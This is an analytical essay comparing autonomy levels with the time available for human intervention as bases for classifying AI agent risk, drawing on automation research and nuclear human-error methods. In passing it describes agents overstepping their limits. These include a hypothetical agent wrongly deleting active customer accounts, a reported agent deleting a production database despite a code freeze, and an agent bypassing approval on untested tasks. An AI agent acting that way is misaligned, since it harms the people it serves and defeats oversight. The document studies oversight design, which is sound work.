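# Time available for human intervention as a basis for classifying AI risk

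## What is being compared: autonomy and time to intervene

A risk classification for AI sorts systems, or the actions they take, into classes and attaches safeguards to each class. Companies and regulators need such schemes because safeguards take money and staff time, and no organisation can apply every safeguard to every system. A system in a low class might need only a log of its activity, while one in a high class might need testing before release, a named person responsible for it, and human approval before each important step. If the basis for sorting is a poor guide to harm, reviewers spend time on systems that could hardly hurt anyone, while a dangerous system runs with only a log.

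One common way to classify AI risk is by autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that a company builds for itself, pairs higher autonomy with more rigorous controls. A rival proposal classifies systems by whether a person has enough time to notice a wrong action and reverse it. The two methods can put the same system in different classes, so the choice between them affects where safeguards are applied.

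### Agents, autonomy and the loop

The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a workable definition: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Making a payment also counts as an action. A chatbot that only writes replies to its user is not an agent under this definition.

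An autonomy level grades how far an AI system decides and acts without a person's direction or approval. For instance, Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The grade describes the arrangement between the agent and its user. It does not cover how the agent's actions affect other people or how quickly those effects occur.

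Writers also describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop", terms familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that a human operator can override, and weapons with the human out of the loop. For AI agents, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can stop the agent, and a person out of the loop learns of its actions afterwards, if at all. The meaning of "out of the loop" varies. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI, uses it only for the complete absence of humans, whereas *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, also applies it to people who get a summary afterwards. The wider sense is more useful here, because someone who reads a summary may still be able to undo something.

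### One wrong action from start to finish

Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its customer database and the job of clearing out dormant accounts.

| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent deletes 2,000 active accounts along with the dormant ones | Start |
| 09:20 | A customer's order fails | First visible sign |
| 10:00 | An engineer reads the complaint and sees that something is wrong | Notice |
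| 10:30 | She traces the fault to the agent | Diagnosis |
| 10:35 | She chooses to cut the agent off and restore the accounts from a backup | Decision |
| 10:40 | She revokes the agent's access | Stop |
| 12:10 | The restoration finishes | Undo |
| 13:00 | A scheduled job overwrites the only good backup | Undoing fails from here on |

The time to irreversibility runs from the start of the action until nobody can prevent or undo the harm, here four hours. The notice delay runs from the start until a responsible person becomes aware that something is wrong, here one hour. Subtracting gives the time available:

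time available = time to irreversibility − notice delay = 240 − 60 = 180 minutes

The time required is what people need, once aware, to diagnose the problem, decide, stop the action and undo its effects. From 10:00 to 12:10 that comes to 130 minutes. The time margin is the ratio of the two:

time margin = time available ÷ time required = 180 ÷ 130 ≈ 1.4

When the margin is below 1, intervention comes too late. Had the engineer sat in a meeting until 11:00, the margin would have been 120 ÷ 130, or about 0.9, and the backup would have vanished ten minutes before she finished. She would have had to notice the problem by 10:50 to save it. For the first twenty minutes of the notice delay, there would have been nothing to see; for the other forty, the sign would have been there but nobody would have been looking. Better alarms would shorten the first interval, and better staffing the second.

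An alert engineer would pause the backup job first, which would push back the deadline. This is one use of a halt, which suspends activity, automatically or on someone's order, so that people can assess it.

This method comes from nuclear power. A 2022 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide to estimating how often people fail at safety tasks measures time from an event such as a reactor trip. The delay lasts until the control room shows a cue and the operators acknowledge it. The system time window lasts until their action is "no longer beneficial", for example because the core has been damaged. The time available is the window minus the delay. The guide compares this with the time operators need, which is cognition time (detecting, understanding, deciding) plus execution time, including walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective gear. If several teams must act together,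 the time they need to coordinate also counts. For AI agents, time is instead measured from the agent's own wrong action, and the window stays open as long as somebody can undo the harm, even if prevention has already failed.

The guide also treats both times as uncertain, so a margin slightly above 1 gives little assurance that there is enough time. Because people can make mistakes even with time to spare, the Commission includes those mistakes when it estimates a human error probability, the chance that people fail to carry out a needed action.

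### Stopping and reversing

When the engineer cuts off the agent at 10:40, that does not restore any accounts. An off switch prevents further harm by stopping an action, but it cannot reverse the harm already done. Reversing that harm usually takes other tools and more time, and sometimes other people. Feng, McDonald and Zhang include what happens after someone presses the off switch among the open questions for their most autonomous level.

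*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident that shows the difference. During a publicised trial of a coding platform, an agent deleted a live production database despite a declared code freeze. Switching the agent off after the deletion would not have recovered the data, which was restored from a snapshot the platform had kept.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in mid-task, distinguishes rolling back an agent from rolling back its effects. Cutting recent material out of the agent's context, the text it works from, rolls back the agent itself, but its changes to the outside world can be rolled back only in part. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for putting the world back exactly as it was: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back without another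 person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. No disclosure meets the last condition, because deleting a message does not make the recipient forget it. Once an agent has delivered a confidential file to a stranger, the time to irreversibility is roughly zero, so any notice delay makes the time available negative.

Waiting can also make reversal harder or more damaging well before it becomes impossible. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of undoing an agent's edits to small text files, including cases where another writer had changed the file in the meantime. Restoring a saved snapshot brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. A merge that compared all the versions kept that work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The 13:00 deadline in the example is therefore a simplification, because in a busy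 database, restoring would have done more damage with each new order that morning.

For this reason, a reversible action means one whose effects can be undone in practice, by someone able and obliged to do it, with tolerable expense and effort. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, an undo needs a deadline, a party who owes it, a channel for evidence and a budget. The newsletter gives the example of a leaked password or access key. Somebody must replace the key, which seems like a five-minute fix, and then find every other system the old key still opens, but often nobody is responsible for that search.

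### Forty files and four steps

The same newsletter compares two agents, the more autonomous of which leaves more time for a person to intervene. A coding agent works for an hour with no person involved, opening forty files, writing tests, failing them and rewriting its own code. The result sits on a branch, a separate line of the code, waiting for a reviewer to read the changes, and has not yet affected any customer. A purchasing agent pays a supplier in four steps, after which the money is in someone else's account.

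The coding agent is more autonomous by ordinary standards because it makes more decisions and works longer without supervision. Yet a bad edit on the branch leads only to a rejected review, and the reviewer can take a week to examine it. With the purchasing agent, the harm may become final at the fourth step, while the buyer may not notice until the wrong goods arrive. The purchasing agent therefore falls in the higher class under a scheme based on time to intervene, but in the lower class under one based on autonomy.

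*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. It adds that access to sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk materially. Most autonomy scales would put the assistant near the safe end because a person must approve the transfer. That person can spend hours reviewing it before clicking, but can't undo a hasty approval afterward. Defenders of autonomy levels can fairly reply that the approval step creates time to intervene where the action itself leaves none.

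Neither agent's position is fixed. TinyFish points out that GitHub, the code-hosting service, bars its cloud agent from merging its own changes by default, but administrators can grant exceptions. Letting the agent merge its own work both raises its autonomy and shortens the time to intervene, which may be why people so easily confuse the two. The time to intervene in a payment also varies. When a US credit card customer disputes a qualifying billing error, the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and at most ninety days, and the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. But if an agent orders the wrong thing while acting within its authority, the mistake may not count as a billing error, in which case this dispute process would not apply.

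Some evidence suggests that this divergence occurs in real use. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls, the single actions agents take through its service, from 1 to 10 on autonomy and separately on risk. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations. The risk scores also measure how bad an error could be, not how long anyone has to fix it. Still, the results are evidence against treating autonomy as a stand-in for risk.

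### Wiener's argument

Concern about the time available to intervene predates AI agents by more than half a century. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that because people build machines, they can step in at any moment and change what the machines do.

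Wiener first replies that machines outpace people at many tasks without being any more intelligent, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. Criticism is useless by then, just as a driver's reaction is useless after the car has hit the wall. He adds that human control works by feedback, and the power to change a machine's course does little good if nobody knows when to use it. He compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position.

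Two of Wiener's examples illustrate different parts of the timeline. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. The boy knows that something is wrong, and the danger comes from the time he would need to stop it. In the other example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. He could have halted production on any working day, so the harm came from the delay in noticing the problem.

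The conclusion people usually quote is that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

Wiener's claim applies only when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, so it is less about autonomy than readers sometimes suppose. He does not rank machines by their independence. His condition excludes a machine that works alone for a month if it works slowly and its owner can undo what it does. But he does not hold that autonomy is harmless. A machine has to run for some time without a person's command before anyone can fail to interrupt it, and he worries that learning machines develop strategies their designers do not understand, which would make problems take longer to diagnose. Where interruption is impossible, he asks that the machine be given the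 right purpose. A time-based classification would instead use the same condition to decide where to require delays, backups and halts, which does not require knowing whether the purpose is right.

### The positions and what divides them

People who accept all these definitions still classify AI risk differently. Some grade by autonomy level and others by the time people have to intervene. Others think a class should reflect how bad the outcome could be, or should combine several factors. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for testing how agents act under risk, treats harm intensity, scale, oversight and reversibility as separate dimensions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses five criteria to set the maximum autonomy allowed for an action. They include consequence, reversibility and "time-criticality", which is the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent reviewer needs. This ratio is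 similar to the time margin, but it concerns the wait before an action more than the chance to repair it afterwards.

A more sceptical position is that human intervention may not be reliable at all. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research that found this in both experts and novices, and found that training did not eliminate it. If so, people may fail to intervene even when the time margin is generous.

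Evidence could help settle much of the disagreement. It could show whether people with more time rescue more situations, and whether a halt can create time where an action leaves none. It could also show whether anyone can estimate the time to irreversibility before an agent acts, and whether the estimate still holds with a faster model or new permissions. Some of the disagreement is about how to rank a trivial but permanent harm against a disaster that people can repair, given Waghmare and Sufi's warning that serious harm may come before any compensation does. Where autonomy and time put the same agent in different classes, researchers need to find out which class better predicted the damage.

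## The case for classifying by autonomy level

Autonomy scales are almost fifty years old, and the best-known one began with undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance through sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do their work alone. The practical course was to divide the work between an operator and a computer, and the ten levels described the possible divisions. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually shorten it to something like this:

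| Level | What the computer does | When the person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Before the action, with no time limit |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Before the action, with no time limit |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Before the action, with no time limit |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Before the action, with no time limit |
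| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time | Before the action, until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person on request | Afterwards, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if it decides to | Afterwards, if a message comes |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The scale provides no point |

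If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single autonomy level describes a whole system poorly, because a computer may do one part of a job alone and leave another part to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore applied levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a computer might diagnose a patient without help while a doctor picks the treatment. They proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on the people who work with it, with the seriousness of its consequences as a secondary criterion.

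The Society of Automotive Engineers' standard J3016 defines six levels of automation for road vehicles. At level 0 the person does all the driving. A level 1 car steers or controls its speed, and a level 2 car does both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to stand by, but it drives only within set limits, such as one city. A level 5 car can drive without those limits.

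For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines each level by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent may do | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Help on request, or suggest an action and wait | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Do its own share of the tasks | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
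| 3 | Consultant | Plan and work for long stretches, asking for advice | Pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Work alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Make every decision and work around obstacles | Read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

### Setting and checking a level before release

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. They illustrate this with an agent asked to write a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, using the same model, tools and request at each level. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis herself. At level 4, the agent consults her only when it needs something such as a login or approval of the report's format. At level 5, she just receives the finished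 report.

A developer can therefore choose an autonomy level before anyone uses the product, but the time margin is harder to know in advance. In the earlier example of the deleted customer accounts, the margin depended on things the agent's developer could hardly have known, such as when a customer complained, whether the engineer was in a meeting and when a backup job ran.

An outsider could also check the level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the evaluation group METR, would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a new submission.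 A new tool, such as one that can change a database, could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The level would help evaluators decide what to test. They might concentrate on long-term planning for a level 4 or 5 agent, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments for level 2 or 3.

To find an agent's level, testers would first give it a set of tasks to do without human help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. If it fell short, they would add a user who could only approve or reject, then one who could also advise, and so on until the agent reached that rate. The least user involvement it needed would determine its level.

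This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while a certificate limits how much an agent will do without asking. An agent might wait for approval on every test task and still bypass the approval step on an untested one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose the scheme but report no trial of it.

### Responsibility and unforeseen harm

When an AI agent causes harm, a court usually has to decide whether somebody failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. This is difficult because nobody programs the agent's route to a goal in advance. The user, the company that trained the model and the company that connected it to its tools can also blame one another.

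Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, borrows a solution from British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a vehicle is not criminally liable for how it drives itself. Insurers compensate victims quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Interface would apply the same principle to agents, so that liability follows control. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 to 3, and more of it would shift to developers at levels 4 and 5. The brief's summary has this shift begin at level 3, so the proposal does not settle where the boundary lies.

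Interface suggests that strict liability may be appropriate for level 5, meaning that a developer could have to pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. This rule would cover harms that nobody had imagined, because it would depend on how little control the user had. A classification by consequence requires some idea of the harm. According to Interface, potential harm is so hard to quantify that regulators rely on substitutes, such as the computing power used in training or a list of high-risk uses. A classification by time has the same problem, since nobody can estimate when an unforeseen harm will become irreversible.

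Tying liability to autonomy level might also change what companies build. A developer facing a higher standard of care at level 5 might prefer to build a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money. But a user who expects the developer to pay for any harm might deploy a level 5 agent carelessly, so Interface wants developers and users to both keep some responsibility. It had little evidence for how this would work, because self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when it published the brief in April 2025.

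Autonomy levels could also help users understand their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Users given a label such as "approver" would at least know what the designer expects of them.

### Ceding control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) link autonomy to harm most directly, arguing in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. Their scale ranks systems by how much control the model has over a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between paths that a developer wrote, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue to another step. At the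 highest level, it writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues assess how fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as autonomy rises. They find only a growing risk for nine of them, and growing benefits as well for the other five, such as efficiency. On accuracy, a simple chatbot's error ends with a wrong answer, but an agent may choose the wrong tool because of an error and then base several further steps on the result. On security, developers can block an agent from contacting outsiders as long as they control what code it can use. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent writes its own code and can open breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

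This is careful reasoning about how harm could happen, but it does not measure harm. It draws on research literature, news, case studies and product marketing, and the authors judged the direction of each risk themselves. Anthropic's scores for real tool calls, described in the previous section, include clear exceptions to the pattern.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The case supports the argument from autonomy because people kept control of the decision, but it also supports the argument from time because they had long enough to compare the systems.

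### How automation affects the people who supervise it

Experiments with human operators provide better evidence. A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments from areas such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it worked at a higher level within one function, took on a later function (choosing an action comes later than analysing information), or took on more functions.

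The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting two conditions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation.

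| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except workload differed significantly from zero in one-tailed tests at the 5 per cent level. People and machines together did better with more automation as long as it worked, and people did worse when it suddenly stopped. The finding on awareness is less certain, since five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. A tau also measures only how consistent a trend is, not how many seconds or errors a breakdown added.

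The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. The researchers attributed the pattern to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern.

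If these results carry over to AI agents, they are a good argument for autonomy levels against the time-based view. Someone who understands the situation less well is likely to notice a problem later and take longer to diagnose it. Raising an agent's autonomy could therefore leave less time to intervene, even if its actions stayed just as reversible.

There are two reasons for caution. Automation improved routine performance, so failures might become rarer as they become harder to handle, and total harm could rise or fall. The experiments also tested whether people, most of them students, could take over a task by hand, which is a different job from recovering a payment or a deleted file.

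Driving research roughly fits the general pattern. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other tasks while the car drove itself were less aware of the driving situation than manual drivers. Drivers of highly automated cars can turn to something else, whereas drivers using cruise control still have to pay attention to the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, but others did not.

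Some specialists doubt that predictions based on levels hold outside the laboratory. David Kaber, whose own experiments are among the 18, questioned both the evidence and its usefulness to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his criticism and describe "a frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what happens in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers face in real operating environments. Wickens, who co-authored the 2000 model, replies in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

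### Where the scales already include time

Several autonomy levels are partly rules about time. At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the computer cannot act until someone approves, so the time before the action is open-ended. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. The 1978 wording instead had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. Levels 7 to 9 affect the notice delay, because they determine whether a person hears about an action automatically, on request or perhaps never.

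A car at level 3 of driving automation needs to give its driver enough warning to take over. Interface notes that the British approach allows control to return to the user "given adequate time or warning", and suggests that AI agents could have equivalent handover points.

However, none of these levels depends on how long an action's effects can be reversed, so saving a draft and paying a supplier can get the same grade. Level 6 also sets no length for the veto period, so an agent that allows ten seconds gets the same grade as one that allows ten hours.

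### Who authorises an action and what it does

This gap is part of the wider objection that a level records who authorises an action, not what the action does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* partly concedes this. It accepts that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. It also lists users who approve without thinking among the unsolved problems of level 4. The paper distinguishes autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it can do very little if its only tool is a calculator.

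*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) adds that a system's actual autonomy level can change while its official level stays the same. Lenders introduced some credit-scoring programs to support human decisions, but reviewers deferred to them more and more until the programs were in effect making the decisions. In high-frequency trading, a person may officially oversee decisions that happen too fast for anyone to intervene. The same model may also summarise articles for one customer and support medical decisions for another, with very different risks.

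The best-known official criticism of autonomy levels is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It recommended that the Pentagon abandon the levels. A mission involves many functions, some controlled by a person and others by the computer, so a single vehicle can be at several levels at once. The committee also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

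The Defense Science Board blamed this partly on military programmes treating the early autonomy levels as a roadmap of increasingly difficult steps. The levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. The Board proposed a framework in which designers divide each function between people and computers. The division can change during a mission, depending on factors such as the complexity of the environment and the required response time.

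The Board's criticism only partly applies to risk classification. The Board believed that the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, and it mainly complained that levels were a poor guide for designing machines. It did not examine whether higher levels led to more harm.

Defenders can also answer the objection about mixed levels by assigning different levels to different functions, as Parasuraman and colleagues had allowed twelve years earlier. An agent could search files freely but need approval for every payment. Certificates would tie a level to particular tools and a particular environment, so a new use would require a new assessment. Even Engin and Hand want to keep categories. They would define them by thresholds on continuous measures, much as doctors use body mass index to define who is overweight. They would adjust the thresholds as systems change, but they warn that changing the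 categories too often would cause confusion.

These answers make autonomy levels more useful, but they rely on other information, such as the type of action and the tools involved. If a company requires approval for payments because the money is hard to recover, it has classified them by reversibility, and the autonomy level is the resulting safeguard. Defenders of autonomy levels can accept this for payments and deletions, whose effects are well understood. But nobody can list in advance every action an agent might take when it writes and runs its own code, and how much control people keep may be one of the few things a developer can specify before release.

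## The case for classifying by time to intervene

An agent's mistake does lasting harm only if nobody corrects it before its effects become permanent. People correct many mistakes in time, as when a clerk moves an invoice that an agent filed in the wrong folder and nobody loses money. But they can do this only if they have at least as much time as the correction takes. Two agents with the same autonomy level can therefore make equally many mistakes, yet one may do far more harm because its mistakes become permanent sooner.

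Some harm happens while people are still correcting a mistake. In the example of the deleted customer accounts, the engineer had restored the accounts by 12:10, but she could not undo the morning's failed orders. One mistake may have several deadlines, one for each kind of harm. The argument applies only to harm that people could still prevent or undo at a given moment, and anyone who uses it has to say which deadline they mean.

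Autonomy scales describe what the agent's user can do, but the time available to intervene also depends on other people. A bank's fraud team might stop a bad payment while the user is asleep, or a supplier might send the money back. Both add time, whatever the agent's autonomy level.

### The chance of running out of time

The US nuclear regulator turns similar reasoning into a formula in its 2022 guide to human error, the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The guide splits the chance that operators fail at a safety task into two parts:

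Pt = P(time required > time available)

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the chance that the task takes longer than people have. Pc is the chance that they get it wrong even with enough time, for instance by misreading an instrument or choosing the wrong remedy. To succeed, they have to avoid both failures, so P, the overall human error probability, is 1 minus the product of the chance of making no error and the chance of finishing in time.

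The time required varies from crew to crew. The NRC recommends describing this variation with a lognormal distribution, in which most crews take about the typical time and a few take much longer. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had compared four distributions with completion times from nuclear control rooms, and the lognormal fitted best. Its shape parameter, which measures spread, was 0.28, meaning that 95 per cent of crews finish within about 1.6 times the median.

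Suppose engineers need a median of 10 minutes to put an agent's mistake right, with the same spread. If they have exactly t minutes, then

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ 10) ÷ 0.28)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 15 minutes, ln 1.5 is 0.405, and dividing by 0.28 gives 1.45. About 7 per cent of the bell curve lies above 1.45, so Pt is 7 per cent. The last column below also assumes that Pc is 5 per cent.

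| Time available | Time margin | Chance of running out of time (Pt) | Overall chance of failure (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 50% | 53% |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 | 7% | 12% |
| 20 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 30 minutes | 3.0 | 0.004% | 5.0% |

A margin of 1 means failure about half the time, because half of all crews are slower than the median. Increasing the time from 10 to 20 minutes cuts the overall chance of failure from 53 to 5.6 per cent, but the next 10 minutes remove only about half a percentage point. The chance of failure never falls below 5 per cent, because people still make errors however much time they have. With this spread, a classifier would gain a lot by separating margins of 1, 1.5 and 2, but almost nothing by separating 3 from 30.

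Suppose two companies use the same payment agent at the same autonomy level, and it makes ten wrong payments a month at each. An autonomy scale would give both arrangements the same grade. But one company's bank holds payments long enough that staff have 20 minutes left to act after an alert reaches them, while the other company's staff have 5. On the figures above, the first company fails to recover about 0.6 payments a month, and the second about 9.9.

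### Uncertain times and hurried people

The table is based on a fixed time available, which the NRC warns understates Pt. In its example, operators need a median of 20 minutes and have a median of 30. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, Pt is 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,700. If it varies around 30 minutes, with a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 35, Pt rises to 0.0029, or about 1 in 345. Using a Weibull distribution instead, which gives more weight to unusually short times, raises Pt to 1 in 40.

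Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, raise the same concern about the time required. Analysts usually record one figure, such as the mean or the slowest time they expect, which can hide how much crews and working conditions differ.

When both times are lognormal, Pt depends on the time margin and the two spreads:

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(time margin) ÷ √(r² + a²))

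Here the time margin is the ratio of the two medians, r is the spread of the time required and a is the spread of the time available. The formula reproduces the NRC's figure of 0.0029. If the company's 20 minutes were only a median, also with a spread of 0.28, Pt would rise from 0.7 to 4 per cent.

For AI agents, both spreads could easily be wider. The 0.28 figure comes from trained operators in control rooms, and the NRC cautions that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. An engineer tracing an unfamiliar fault in an agent often has no rehearsed procedure to follow. If the spread of the time required were twice as large, an engineer guaranteed 20 minutes would still have an 11 per cent chance of running out of time.

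Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace. The NRC counts errors made under time pressure as part of Pc, so with a short window, fewer people finish and those who do make more mistakes. In practice, Pc would be higher in the 10-minute row of the table than in the 30-minute row.

Autonomy can affect these quantities too. In the NRC's method, analysts first estimate Pc from how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is, then adjust it for up to seventeen other factors, including training, staffing and fatigue. The loss of awareness that some automation experiments found could therefore raise Pc as well as reduce the time margin. Someone who classifies by time can accept those experiments and put their results into the formula. But the formula leaves out how often the agent goes wrong, which may also depend on autonomy.

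### What a correction needs

NRC analysts count on operators to correct their own errors only when four conditions are all met. These conditions apply just as well to an AI agent's errors.

| Condition | The deleted customer accounts | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| There is a way back | A backup still holds the accounts | The time to irreversibility is zero |
| A cue shows that something is wrong | A customer's order fails | The notice delay has no end |
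| Someone is responsible for watching for the cue | An engineer reads the complaints | The notice delay depends on luck |
| The cue comes early enough | She sees the problem three hours before the backup disappears | The time required exceeds the time available |

A major reason to classify by time is that the time margin falls when backups, alarms or staffing are missing. If a company scored each of these safeguards separately, a perfect backup would still score well even if it were useless because nobody would learn of a deletion until a month later.

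The NRC also warns against treating a second look as independent of the original error, because whatever misled people the first time may mislead them again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the paper on automated software security, applies a similar idea to people who review an AI system's work. If reviewers read the system's verdict before forming their own view, their errors come to resemble the system's, so the paper asks them to record a judgement first. Extra time does little to help a reviewer who has already accepted the agent's account of what it did.

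### An older way of counting time

NRC staff were using available time to estimate human error long before the 2022 guide. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) describes a simpler technique, dating from 1994, that NRC analysts have used for tasks such as judging how serious an inspection finding is. An analyst starts from a base error rate, which is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, and multiplies it by a number for each factor that helps or hinders the operators, including the time available.

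Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, examined the multipliers for use in the petroleum industry and proposed replacements:

| Time to diagnose the problem | SPAR-H multiplier | Proposed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Too little, whatever the operators do | Failure is certain | Failure is certain |
| Barely enough (in SPAR-H, two-thirds of the average time needed) | 10 | 50 |
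| Enough, but under high or moderate time pressure | No such level | 10 |
| Enough on average | 1 | 1 |
| Extra (in SPAR-H, up to twice the time needed and over 30 minutes) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| More than twice the time needed and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | No such level |

Laumann and Rasmussen criticised SPAR-H's multipliers for omitting an older handbook's entry for the first ten minutes after an alarm, when the handbook puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent. SPAR-H's developers said they had matched the multipliers to that handbook. Several other methods also start at 50 per cent, and a multiplier of 50 would give SPAR-H the same figure. Laumann and Rasmussen also found the multiplier of 0.01 very optimistic, since it implies that people with plenty of time misdiagnose a problem only once in 10,000 attempts.

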